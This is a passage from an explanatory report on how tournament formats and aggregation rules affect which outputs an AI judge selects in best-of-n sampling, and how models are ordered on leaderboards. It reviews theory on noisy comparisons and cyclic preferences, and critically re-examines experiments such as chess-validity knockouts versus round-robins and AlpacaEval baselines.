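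Adding entrants usually lowers the best player's chance of winning, because it adds rivals and rounds. But Ryvkin and Ortmann (2008) found that in knockouts and round-robins this chance can fall and then rise as the field grows, if the distribution of ability has a fat tail, meaning that exceptional players are fairly common. This is probably because the best of many such players tends to be far ahead of the second-best. In best-of-n selection, generating more answers could therefore make the judge's task harder or easier, depending on whether the model occasionally writes an outstanding one. Devriesere and colleagues call the effect of the number of entrants a "blind spot" in the research.

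### What the simulations leave out

The main simulations don't allow cycles. Sziklai and colleagues rule them out by requiring strong stochastic transitivity, and leave intransitive probabilities to future research. Csató and Appleton also rule out cycles, by giving each competitor a single strength.

Glenn and Searls are partial exceptions, because their formulas accept any table of win probabilities, including a cyclic one. But they used the formulas to calculate how often the best player wins, and "best player" has no clear meaning if every player has an opponent who usually beats them.

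The sports results are therefore useful for an AI judge that makes independent errors about a true ranking. They can't show which format works best when preferences form a cycle and a knockout's bracket can decide the winner. They may also overstate the value of repeated matches, because the simulations generate a new random result for each rematch.

### How cyclic are real games?

Real games contain cycles, mostly among players of middling skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines nine games, including Go on a tiny board, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. For most of them, the researchers created about 1,000 programs of different strength, including some built to lose, and had them play one another.

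They then sorted the programs into layers. The top layer contains the programs in a maximal lottery, a random mixture that no program beats on average. Removing those programs and repeating the calculation gives the next layer. A large layer means many programs of similar strength counter one another. In these games, the layers were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle, like a spinning top.

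Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is, and the two sides then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair. Nobody plays Go this way. A written answer can't adapt to its rival, so an AI judge's cycles must come from the judge or from the different strengths of the answers.

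Records of human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it by counting three-way cycles in games from two online chess sites. *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found most cycles at win rates between 40% and 60%.

Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because a candidate can be in a cyclic triple only with one opponent that it beats and one that beats it. A candidate with 50 wins and 50 losses has 2,500 such pairs of opponents, while one with 95 wins and five losses has 475. Even random results would therefore put most cycles in the middle of the ranking. The layers that Czarnecki and colleagues use don't have this problem.

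If AI judges follow the same pattern, a clearly outstanding answer will rarely be in a cycle. But best-of-n selection often compares answers of similar quality, where contradictions are most common.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on every call, and its errors are independent. The majority of three calls is right 90% of the time, and the majority of nine 98%. Feige and colleagues studied this kind of error in 1994. In *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tightened their estimates of how many comparisons it takes to sort a list or find its maximum.

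Finding the best candidate takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) shows that, for a fixed chance of success, the number of comparisons needed to find the best candidate grows in proportion to n, the number of candidates. Sorting takes a number proportional to n log n. A knockout can keep the number proportional to n by repeating each comparison more times in later rounds, when few matches remain and a mistake about the leading candidate would waste the earlier work.

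Repeating a comparison is useless if the judge always gives the same answer. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) analyses this case. It assumes that each pair has one verdict, which is right with probability above one half, and that errors on different pairs are independent. No method can reliably recover the whole order, because the only direct evidence about two candidates adjacent in the order is a single unreliable verdict.

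A candidate's results against other opponents still help to rank it. Braverman and Mossel prove that the order which contradicts the fewest verdicts, the Kemeny ranking, is very probably close to the true order. With n candidates, the average candidate is off by a number of places that doesn't grow with n, and the most misplaced one by a number proportional to log n. They also give a method that finds such an order from about n log n comparisons, so the judge doesn't need to compare every pair.

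Feng and colleagues' repeated runs suggested that errors of this kind are common in AI judges. Repeating a comparison also doesn't remove strong position bias, because four calls, two in each order, produce a tie and the developer still has to choose at random.

A judge's errors may also depend on how close the answers are. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) gives a guarantee that holds even if those errors repeat and form cycles. Suppose the judge is always right when one answer is more than 10% better than the other, but may give any verdict on closer pairs. The best answer is then at most 21% better than the winner of a round-robin.

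To see why, call the best answer A and suppose that another answer, W, is worse than that limit allows. W can beat only answers that are at most 10% better than itself. All of those are more than 10% worse than A, so A beats them too. A also beats W, so A has more wins and W can't be the winner.

In each round of a knockout, the best remaining answer may lose to a slightly worse one, and the gap can be as much as 10%. These gaps compound, so with eight candidates the best can be up to 33% better than the winner, and with 1,024 it can be more than twice as good.

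### Knockouts and leagues with guarantees

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to best-of-n selection. A model writes n solutions to a problem, each either correct or incorrect, and then judges them itself in one of two tournaments.

In the knockout, the judge compares each pair k times and the majority decides, with ties broken at random. The guarantee needs two assumptions:

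- The model writes a correct solution with some probability g above zero.
- The judge prefers the correct solution with a probability of at least c, above one half, for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution.

The probability that the knockout returns an incorrect solution is then at most

(1 − g)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × e^(−2k(c − 0.5)²)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first part is the chance that no solution is correct. For the second, pick any correct solution and follow its path through the bracket. If it meets another correct solution, a correct one advances whatever the judge decides. If it meets an incorrect one, the majority of k calls must be right. There are at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ such matches, and the exponential term limits the chance of a mistake in each.

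If 30% of candidates are correct and the judge is right 80% of the time, ten candidates and 25 calls per match guarantee at least a 90% chance that the winner is correct. More candidates can also make up for an unreliable judge. With one call per match, the winner is correct 72% of the time with eight candidates and 96% with 64.

In the league, each solution plays k randomly chosen opponents and the one with the highest win rate is selected. This amounts to estimating Borda scores. The judge may be wrong about particular pairs, but some correct solutions must have an average win rate higher than that of every incorrect solution, by a margin of at least Δ. If the model writes such a strong correct solution with probability s, the chance of failure is at most

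(1 − s)ⁿ + 2n × e^(−kΔ²/8) + 2n × e^(−(n − 1)Δ²/8)

The last two parts of the bound account for chance variation in the match results and in which candidates are sampled. The bound is very conservative. If all correct solutions are of one kind and all incorrect solutions are of another, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives a Δ of 0.3. A 90% guarantee then requires almost 1,000 candidates, with about as many matches for each.

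A cycle can break either guarantee, but it breaks the knockout's more easily. Each solution in a cycle beats the next, so a cycle that includes both correct and incorrect solutions must have an incorrect one beating a correct one. That violates the knockout's assumption about the judge. A cycle of only correct or only incorrect solutions does no harm.

The league's assumption can hold despite a mixed cycle if the correct solution does well enough in its other comparisons. In the four-candidate example from earlier sections, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If only B is correct, the league's assumption holds, because B has the highest average win rate. If only A or only C is correct, the assumption fails. The knockout's assumption fails in all three cases.

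The league's assumption can also fail without a cycle. Chen and colleagues give an example in which A, the only correct solution, beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 90% of the time. The model writes C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. A's average win rate is 58%, but B's is 72% because B usually beats C, the most common answer. A league with enough matches would select B, while a knockout with enough calls per match would select A.

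Chen and colleagues tested a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on graduate-level science questions. The knockout raised accuracy from 45% with one solution to 55% with 64, and the league raised it from 45% with one to 53% with 16. When both formats used the same solutions, neither was consistently better and the differences were small. The models are now old, and the researchers ran each combination of model and question set only once.

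Repeating the comparisons helped very little. For each single model, two calls per match, one in each order, did about as well as more calls. For the mixture, four calls were enough to cover both orders and both models. Chen and colleagues explain that they used a low temperature, so another call with the same prompt usually gave the same verdict.

A different judge can add more information than another call to the same one. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time on one problem and guesses on another, while a second model has the opposite strengths. Choosing between them at random for each call gives 60% accuracy on both problems, which satisfies the knockout's assumption. In the league, new opponents also helped more than repeated calls. With 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving once each had faced about four or five opponents.

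### What kind of winner to look for

A program can choose each comparison based on the results so far and stop once they identify a winner with enough confidence, rather than follow a fixed schedule. Researchers call the problem of choosing these comparisons "dueling bandits", after an older problem about learning which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", pays best. The number of comparisons needed depends on how "winner" is defined.

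If there is a Condorcet winner, the program can confirm it by comparing it with every rival until each result is clear. The number of comparisons needed against each rival grows with 1/gap², where the gap is the winner's win rate against that rival minus 50%. Confirming a 51% win rate takes roughly 900 times as many comparisons as confirming an 80% win rate.

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows how to avoid some of those comparisons. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate more than half the time, so the program can rule out a candidate by finding any other that clearly beats it. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 80% of the time, while C beats B 90% of the time. The program can rule out B because it usually loses to C, without the many comparisons needed to show that A beats B.

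It isn't known in advance which opponent will beat B most clearly, so the program has to balance the comparisons needed to find a strong opponent against those needed to confirm a narrower result. Saad and colleagues prove that their method's balance is close to the best possible. The shortcut disappears under strong stochastic transitivity, because the best candidate is then also every rival's toughest opponent.

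If there is a cycle at the top, no Condorcet winner exists and these guarantees don't apply. A Copeland winner always exists, and *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) notes that it is the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But finding it may require the program to settle many more pairs, because a candidate's Copeland score depends on whether it beats each of the other candidates.

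A Borda winner also always exists, and the search for it is simpler. The program compares each candidate with random opponents and tracks its win rate, as in the league. The number of comparisons needed depends on how close the average win rates are, not on how close each pair is. In the four-candidate example, the closest pair is B and C, at 55%, but the average win rates of B and A differ by less than two percentage points. Finding the Borda winner would therefore take several times as many comparisons as finding which candidate in each pair wins more often. It takes fewer when two leading candidates are almost even with each other but one does much better against the rest.

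### Two ways to spend 28 verdicts

With eight candidates, 28 verdicts are enough for either a knockout with four verdicts per match or a round-robin with one verdict per pair. Suppose one candidate is the best and the judge prefers it to each rival with the same probability. The other seven are equally good, so each verdict between two of them has a 50% chance of going either way. The table shows the chance that each format selects the best candidate, with ties broken at random.

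| Judge's accuracy on the best candidate | Knockout, independent errors | Knockout, repeated errors | Round-robin, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| 70% | 48% | 34% | 43% |
| 80% | 72% | 51% | 65% |
| 90% | 92% | 73% | 86% |

At 80% accuracy, the best candidate wins a match decided by four independent verdicts 89.6% of the time. It must win three matches to win the knockout, so its chance is 0.896³, or 72%. If all four verdicts on a pair are always the same, its chance is 0.8³, or 51%, the same as with one verdict per match, or seven in total. The round-robin gives the same result in both cases because it compares each pair only once.

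Most real judges make some errors that repeat and others that are random. Suppose a judge is always wrong about one in ten of the best candidate's pairs and errs at random in one in nine comparisons of the other pairs. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but the knockout's chance of finding the best candidate falls to 66%, almost the same as the round-robin's. The round-robin is better if more than about half of the errors repeat.

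If the errors are independent and ties are broken at random, the majority of four verdicts is no more accurate than the majority of three. A developer could instead use three verdicts for each first-round match and five for each semifinal and the final. That takes 27 verdicts and raises the best candidate's chance of winning from 72% to 80%.

The round-robin's result depends more than the knockout's on how the other candidates compare with each other. Suppose the judge prefers the best candidate to each rival 80% of the time but never errs when comparing the other seven, which have a clear order. The second-best candidate beats all six below it and averages 6.2 wins, while the best averages 5.6. The round-robin selects the best candidate 36% of the time, or 49% if two-way ties go to the candidate that won the pair's own comparison. The knockout's chances don't change, so it does better even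 if the judge makes the same errors every time a comparison is repeated.

That pattern is extreme, since a judge that never confuses the second-best with the third would be unlikely to confuse the best with the eighth 20% of the time. But it shows that the choice between the two formats depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong and whether it repeats its mistakes. A developer can check both by having the judge compare every pair in a small sample several times, in each order.

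## Does the format change which output an AI judge selects?

The format changes which output an AI judge selects on some prompts, although the average score often changes little. In the most direct experiment, a round-robin solved 17 more of 300 chess problems than a knockout, but used four times as many comparisons. Most other studies changed the judge or the candidates along with the format, so the format's effect is harder to isolate.

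### Four formats on the same chess problems

Guan and Du compared formats on a task they call chess validity. A model reads the moves of a game and has to supply a legal destination for the last move, which is left incomplete. GPT-5.2 wrote eight outputs for each of 300 problems, and five GPT-5-mini verifiers voted on every match.

| Format | Matches | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
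| Knockout | 7 | 210 | 70.0% |
| Swiss system, three rounds | 12 | 211 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 217 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin, most wins (Copeland) | 28 | 227 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 240 | 80.0% |

At least one of the eight outputs was correct on 240 problems. The knockout failed to select a correct output on 30 of them and the round-robin on 13, so the round-robin closed 57% of the gap between the knockout and perfect selection, which would have missed none. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 17, which would be about 2.6 standard errors even if the two formats had failed on entirely different problems, the case where the standard error is largest.

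Guan and Du conclude that the aggregation rule "barely matters" and that a knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons. A single output from GPT-5.2 is correct on 172 problems (57.3%). The knockout adds 38 to that number and the round-robin adds 55, so the knockout achieves 69% of the round-robin's improvement with a quarter of the matches. The knockout is efficient, but the round-robin's 21 additional matches yield 17 more correct answers, which is a worthwhile gain for a developer who can run them.

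The Swiss result is almost no evidence about the effect of format, because with eight candidates and three rounds a Swiss tournament picks its winner in the same way as a knockout. The four first-round winners play one another in the second round, the two still unbeaten meet in the third, and the winner of that match has the best record. The other five matches decide only the lower places. The Swiss tournament was therefore a second knockout with a new draw, and the outputs it selected solved one more problem than those selected by the first.

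Double elimination solved seven more problems than the knockout, though that gain could be luck, and it took about twice as many matches. A knockout among 16 outputs, which takes 15 matches, also reached 72.3%, although GPT-5.2 had to write twice as many outputs.

Guan and Du also tested three of the formats on a task with no single correct answer, in which the model suggests a chess move in a position from a grandmaster game. The engine Stockfish scored the resulting positions in pawns, where higher is better.

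| Format | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Swiss system | 1.940 | 0.173 |
| Double elimination | 1.905 | 0.194 |
| Knockout, range over five random draws | 1.982–2.104 | 0.133–0.206 |

The formats rank in opposite orders for the two models. For both models, the gap between the best and worst formats is smaller than the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest draws of a knockout, so these results don't favour any of the three. The researchers ran the full round-robin only on GPT-5.2's chess validity outputs.

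### Where a better format could help

A better format can't rescue a problem for which every output is wrong, and it isn't needed where the knockout already finds a correct one. Guan and Du counted the problems in between, where a knockout among 16 outputs passed over a correct one:

| Task | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics contest) | 6.5% | 1.1% |
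| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Chess validity | 0.0% | 8.7% |

These percentages are the most that a different format could add. On HMMT with GPT-5.2, no format could have gained more than 1.1 percentage points, because 57% of the problems had no correct output. A small difference between formats there would be weak evidence about the formats themselves.

Humanity's Last Exam has the most room for improvement, but changing the tournament format may not improve results there. With eight outputs per question, the number of correct selections varied by only four or five out of 300 across five random draws. The verifiers may have preferred the wrong output most of the time, in which case more matches would not help.

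The researchers found two recurring causes of failure. In some matches, a narrow majority of the verifiers chose the wrong output. In others, a correct output lost to a strong rival in an early round.

### What five random draws reveal

Guan and Du repeated their knockouts with five random draws per problem to see how much the draw mattered. On chess validity with GPT-5.2, accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% (206 to 214 problems solved). They describe this variation as small compared with the differences between their method and others.

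The draw made a noticeable difference on some tasks. On HMMT, which has 93 problems, the outputs selected from GPT-5.2 solved between 34 and 38 across five draws. A simpler method, in which the same verifiers approve or reject each output separately and the output with the most approvals wins, also solved 34, so an unlucky draw could remove the tournament's whole advantage. When GPT-5.2 suggested chess moves, results varied by 0.12 pawns across the five draws, about the same as the tournament's lead over the approval method.

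The results on many individual problems can also change while the totals stay within a narrow range, because a draw that helps on one problem may hurt on another. The chess validity totals had a spread of eight problems, which suggests a standard deviation of three or four. A problem adds the most variation when a new draw is as likely to give a wrong selection as a correct one, and even then it would take about 47 such problems to produce that standard deviation. Five draws give only a rough estimate, but a spread of eight would be unlikely with fewer than about 17 affected problems.

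Random tie-breaking may account for some of this. But if the verdicts stayed the same across draws, the draw could have mattered only on problems without a Condorcet winner, where the leading outputs formed a cycle. If the verifiers judged the matches again for each draw, random errors could have had the same effect.

The round-robin's lead over the knockout is ambiguous in the same way. Each verifier was transitive in most triples. A round-robin can also beat a knockout without any cycles, because one wrong verdict affects the result less when each output plays seven matches.

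### Other ways to spend 28 matches

The round-robin used 28 matches and the knockout used seven. A fairer test would run each knockout match four times, so that both formats used 28. Guan and Du did not run that test. They did run knockouts with one or five judgments per match, but with the five verifiers replaced by a generic judge that simply picked the better solution.

| Method, with GPT-5.2's outputs | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess validity |
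|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one generic judgment | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Knockout, five generic judgments | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Separate approvals by five verifiers | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, five verifiers | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

Collecting five times as many judgments raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. If repeating the verifiers' votes had a similar effect, a knockout with 28 matches would still do worse than the round-robin on chess validity.

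*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also found modest gains from judging each match more than once. Its judges reason in writing before they choose between two answers, and the researchers used knockout tournaments to select one of 32 answers to science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The larger judge selected a correct answer 77.4% of the time with one judgment per match, and 79.7% of the time when the majority of five judgments decided each match. The smaller judge improved from 66.8% to 68.2%.

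A knockout among 32 answers takes 31 comparisons, or 155 with five judgments per match, while a round-robin takes 496. *Reward Reasoning Model* recommends a knockout for finding the best answer, and a round-robin with Elo ratings when every answer needs a score, for example to train another model.

In the chess experiment, changing what the judge was asked improved accuracy more than changing the format. Replacing the generic judge with five verifiers, each checking one aspect of the solution, raised a knockout's accuracy by 10.7 points. Switching from that knockout to a full round-robin added 5.7 points.

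### Choosing among answers instead of outputs

Many solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same answer, so a developer can also count how often each answer appears. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) studied how to combine these counts with a judge's comparisons. For each of four mathematics contests, they took solutions written by between 15 and 58 models. The judge, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, scored each solution separately and estimated the probability that one solution was better than another.

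A contest problem whose correct answer is 254 illustrates the weakness of a knockout. Of six solutions, two gave the answer 128, and the others gave 2, 254, 0 and 4. The knockout eliminated 254 in the second round because the judge gave it only a 40% chance of being better than 128, and 2 went on to win. Choosing the most common answer would have returned 128, and scoring each solution separately and choosing the highest score would have returned 0.

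When the researchers combined all the comparisons, the answer 254 came first. Its average preference probabilities against each answer add up to 3.53, compared with 2.85 for the answer 2. One narrow defeat lowers this sum only slightly, but it eliminates an answer from a knockout. This is a single example chosen to illustrate a method, so it doesn't show how often the format changes the winner.

To calculate each answer's total, the Joint Consistency method starts with the answer's average preference probability against every answer, as a Borda count does. It then adds half the sum of the separate scores for all solutions that reach the answer, which favours common answers. Finally, it subtracts a penalty if solutions with the same answer fare differently in their comparisons. A simpler version omits the penalty and adds the separate scores to a Borda count.

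The table shows average accuracy over the four contests and three sample sizes, then over six sets of weaker models' solutions to one contest. The middle column shows whether a method gives an answer more weight when more solutions reach it.

| Method | Favours common answers | All models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution at random | – | 75.4% | 30.2% |
| Highest separate score | No | 88.8% | 52.1% |
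| Most common answer | Yes | 94.8% | 50.3% |
| Highest sum of separate scores | Yes | 96.5% | 56.9% |
| Knockout | Yes | 95.1% | 45.8% |
| Elo | No | 80.7% | 41.4% |
| Copeland | No | 85.0% | 54.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | No | 86.2% | 55.2% |
| Borda plus separate scores | Yes | 96.9% | 61.9% |
| Joint Consistency | Yes | 97.1% | 61.9% |

The knockout scored ten points higher than Copeland when all models were included, the reverse of what Guan and Du found, but the two rules had different entrants. The knockout started with individual solutions, so an answer shared by 20 solutions had 20 chances to win. Copeland, Elo and Bradley-Terry compared only the four most common answers, counting each once. Every method that favours common answers scored above 94%, while the rest scored below 89%.

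A test in the same paper supports this explanation. Removing the separate scores from the Borda version, and with them the advantage of common answers, lowered average accuracy from 96.9% to 86.2%. Bradley-Terry has the same accuracy, as expected when every pair has been compared equally often.

Elo's low score also comes from how the researchers computed the ratings. They processed the comparisons once, in a shuffled order, with a step size of 400 instead of the 16 or 32 common in chess. A win between two equally rated answers then moves each rating by 200 points, so the last few comparisons can overturn the ranking from all the earlier ones. The result is a reason to avoid that setting, but it is little evidence of how Elo ratings fitted to all comparisons at once would perform.

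How common an answer is gives a good guide to whether it is correct only if the models are usually right. With solutions from the 30 weakest models, the knockout was more accurate than Copeland (83.6% vs. 63.7%), but with solutions from only the three weakest, Copeland was more accurate (26.7% vs. 9.3%). Correct answers were rare among the solutions from those three models, and a rule that gives each answer one vote can still select a rare answer. In another run with weaker models, removing the separate scores from the Borda version raised its accuracy from 62.8% to 66.0%.

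The knockout's 9.3%, however, is lower than the 11.2% expected from picking one solution at random. A judge good enough to bring Copeland to 26.7% should not make a knockout worse than random selection, so something else about how the researchers ran the knockout may have lowered its score.

Which answers enter the tournament can also matter more than how many comparisons the judge makes. Yao and colleagues ran Joint Consistency on eight difficult questions, using comparisons but no separate scores. With the four most common answers entered, it was correct 85.6% of the time and judging cost $1.85. Including the 20 most common lowered accuracy to 63.1% and raised the cost to $38.75. Rare answers are usually wrong, and each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. They can also change the order of the leading answers, as weak candidates can under Borda.

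Joint Consistency's advantage over the sum of separate scores came almost entirely from hard problems. On the 20 hardest questions, it led by 2.5 to 4 points, depending on the sample size. Each question is worth 5 points, so the lead was less than one question on average.

### Comparisons against separate scores

Landesberg found that scoring each answer separately did better than a full round-robin in a strict test with four answers per prompt. The figures below show how much of the possible improvement over random selection each method achieved.

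| Method | Judgments per prompt | GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | GPT-5, 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 4 | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| Full round-robin | 6 | 12.3% | 68.6% |
| Partial round-robin | 4 | 14.5% | 73.2% |

The round-robin did worse with both judges and used more than twice as much text, but the samples are small. Landesberg's main experiment had 5,000 prompts and a margin of error of about two points for this measure. If results vary as much from prompt to prompt here, each figure has a standard error of about eight points with 100 prompts and 13 points with 40, so the gaps of 14 and 11 points could be chance.

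Other results also suggest that the figures are unstable. Leaving out two of the six comparisons improved the result for both judges, which is hard to explain unless the comparisons were nearly useless or the difference was luck. GPT-5's separate scores achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement in this pilot but only 21.0% in the main experiment, so the pilot's 40 prompts were either unusually easy or different in some other way.

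A larger test by Landesberg suggests the opposite. On 3,741 prompts with four answers each, adding up GPT-5's pairwise verdicts achieved 51.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But almost no prompts had verdicts on all six pairs, so this wasn't a true round-robin either.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more broadly. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters each selected one of ten responses to each problem in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Most judges compared all 45 pairs of responses in a round-robin. Judges that could give ratings also scored each response on its own, from 1 to 5.

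The round-robin did better on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, a set of programming problems, every approach did worse than using the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. The judges often gave the top rating to many responses, and the most lenient judge rated all ten equally. The result could then range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied responses was chosen.

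A coarse scale therefore explains part of the advantage of direct comparisons, as it did in Landesberg's matched pairs. When two answers in those pairs got the same score but one was better, GPT-5's direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time. On another benchmark, only 19% of scores tied, and choosing answers by their separate scores already achieved 86.7% of the possible improvement, which left little for comparisons to add.

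Scoring each answer several times can also break ties. Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, and selection accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the two leading answers, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Direct comparisons also have to be accurate enough to help. On GPT-5.2's outputs, a knockout with Guan and Du's generic judge did worse than having five specialised verifiers approve or reject each output separately, even when the generic judge made five judgments per match. When those verifiers compared outputs directly instead, the knockout did better than separate approval. Direct comparison helped when the judge had a specific aspect to examine, but it did not make up for a vague question.

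Some studies often cited for knockouts don't isolate the effect of the format. Liu (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, used a knockout to choose among solutions to mathematics problems and reported a 40% to 60% relative improvement over earlier scoring models on the harder half. The comparison changes both the judge and the selection method, so a better judge could account for the entire improvement.

Sandan and colleagues used a knockout tournament to grade answers rather than to pick a winner. With three judges from the Llama family, the average correlation with human grades rose from 0.405 when answers were scored separately to 0.475 with the knockout. For the largest judge, however, the correlation on translations fell from 0.397 to 0.268. An answer's grade is its average score over all its matches, so the overall improvement may come from comparing answers side by side, and it is weak evidence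 about which answer should win.

They also found that grades for exam answers that survived the first round agreed better with human graders than grades for eliminated answers, and attributed this to the additional comparisons. But the surviving answers were generally the ones the judge preferred, and they may have been easier to grade. For translations, grades for the eliminated ones agreed better with human graders.

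### The same accuracy with a different winner

Most of these experiments measure how often the selected output is correct or how good it is on average. Neither measures how often two formats select different outputs. If two formats pick different correct solutions to a problem, their accuracy on it is the same.

When several outputs are correct, tournaments commonly select different outputs but are equally accurate. On the chess validity problems that had at least one correct output, nearly six of GPT-5.2's eight outputs were correct on average. If the verifiers had no preference among six correct outputs and never chose a wrong one, two knockouts with separately drawn brackets would select different outputs five times out of six, and both would have perfect accuracy.

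Having several correct outputs also protects accuracy against an unlucky draw, as Guan and Du point out. Their verifiers preferred the correct output in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If that rate applied independently to every such match, a knockout of eight with a random draw would select a correct output with these probabilities:

| Correct outputs among eight | Chance that a correct one wins |
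|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 97% |

A single wrong verdict is enough to fail a problem if it goes against the only correct output, but if four outputs are correct, another usually survives. All formats will therefore score about the same on a benchmark with many correct outputs per problem. In one of Guan and Du's examples, two of eight solutions to a contest problem were correct and both reached the final, so the last match could change which solution the user saw but not the score.

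On chess validity, the round-robin solved 17 more problems than the knockout, so the two formats must have selected different outputs on at least 17 problems, or 5.7% of the total. The true number could be much higher, because this minimum leaves out switches between two correct outputs or two wrong ones. Guan and Du report the scores and describe some of the failures, but do not count how often the selected output changed.

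Yao and colleagues show the selected answers only for the problem whose answer is 254, where five methods selected four different answers. Elsewhere they report only accuracy. The methods choose among final answers, so two solutions that reach the same answer count as the same choice.

Landesberg comes closer to measuring the change by counting how often each method selects the best answer according to the reference scores. In the test with 3,741 prompts, separate scoring selected it 31.8% of the time and pairwise comparison 40.8%, so the two methods selected different answers on at least 9% of prompts. This count misses cases where one method selects the second-best answer and the other selects the worst.

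If changing the tournament format only swaps one correct solution to a mathematics problem for another, the change may not matter to the user. It matters more for an essay or a piece of advice, where two responses can be equally good on average but recommend different things. A developer can measure how often the format changes the selected output without knowing which response is better. They can store the judge's verdicts from a full round-robin, apply different brackets and aggregation rules to them, and compare the winners.

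## Does the format change the order of models on a leaderboard?

Changing the format can reorder the models on a leaderboard, mainly those close in strength. The choice of opponents usually matters more than the rule for combining the results. The common rules tend to give nearly the same order when every pair of models has been compared equally often, but they can produce quite different rankings from the same votes when some pairs have been compared far more often than others.

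### Twenty baselines, twenty rankings

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues tested how much the baseline affects the ranking by using each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. This gave them 20 rankings of the same models, based on the same answers to 805 prompts. Only four models had the same position in every ranking. On average across pairs of rankings, 61% of the models had the same position in both.

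Whether models keep their exact position is a strict test, because one model that moves seven places also shifts the seven models it passes. If 61% of 20 models keep their position, about eight do not. Four swaps between neighbours could cause that, and they would reverse only four of the 190 pairs. The 61% figure is also compatible with much larger moves, so it shows that the order is unstable but not how far models typically move.

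Some of the instability may be ordinary sampling error. A win rate near 50% over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the 20 models' win rates run from 5.8% to 57.5%, an average gap of 2.7 points between neighbours. Even a judge whose preferences fit a single scale of strength would therefore give slightly different orders with different baselines. To separate sampling error from intransitivity, a researcher could keep the baseline fixed, change the prompts, and see how often the order still changes.

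The baseline's strength also affects how well it separates the other models. Suppose one model is 35 Elo points stronger than another. Their win rates are 55% and 50% against a baseline as strong as the weaker model, and 10.9% and 9.1% against a baseline 400 points stronger. With 805 prompts, the gap is about two standard errors in the first case but only 1.2 in the second, so a very strong baseline makes weak models harder to rank.

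### How the order changes without a cycle

The average win rates in this experiment contained no cycles. The order can still depend on the baseline, as in this example with three models:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 60% |
| B | 48% | – | 65% |
| C | 40% | 35% | – |

A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the preferences are transitive. With A or B as the baseline, the order is A, B, C. With C as the baseline, B comes first because it beats C by a wider margin than A does.

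Every baseline gives the same order, apart from ties, if all the win rates meet strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter of the two standards described earlier. When A beats B, this standard requires A to beat C at least as often as B does. In Xu and colleagues' data, the win rates for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o narrowly miss it. The two models are level when GPT-4o is the baseline, but four points apart when Claude 3 Opus is.

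Careful judging reduces this kind of inconsistency but does not remove it. When Xu and colleagues randomly kept only one of their four judge calls per pair of answers, the average win rates deviated about a third more from a single scale of strength. They repeated this 50 times and got almost the same result each time.

### Comparing every model with every other

Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. They compared the resulting order with the style-adjusted leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. For some rankings, they also corrected for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

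The table gives two measures of agreement. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions, and Kendall's compares the order of each pair of models. The last column converts Kendall's correlation into the number of pairs, out of 190, that are in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena's.

| Ranking | Length correction | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | No | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
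| Round-robin | No | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval | Yes | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin | Yes | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

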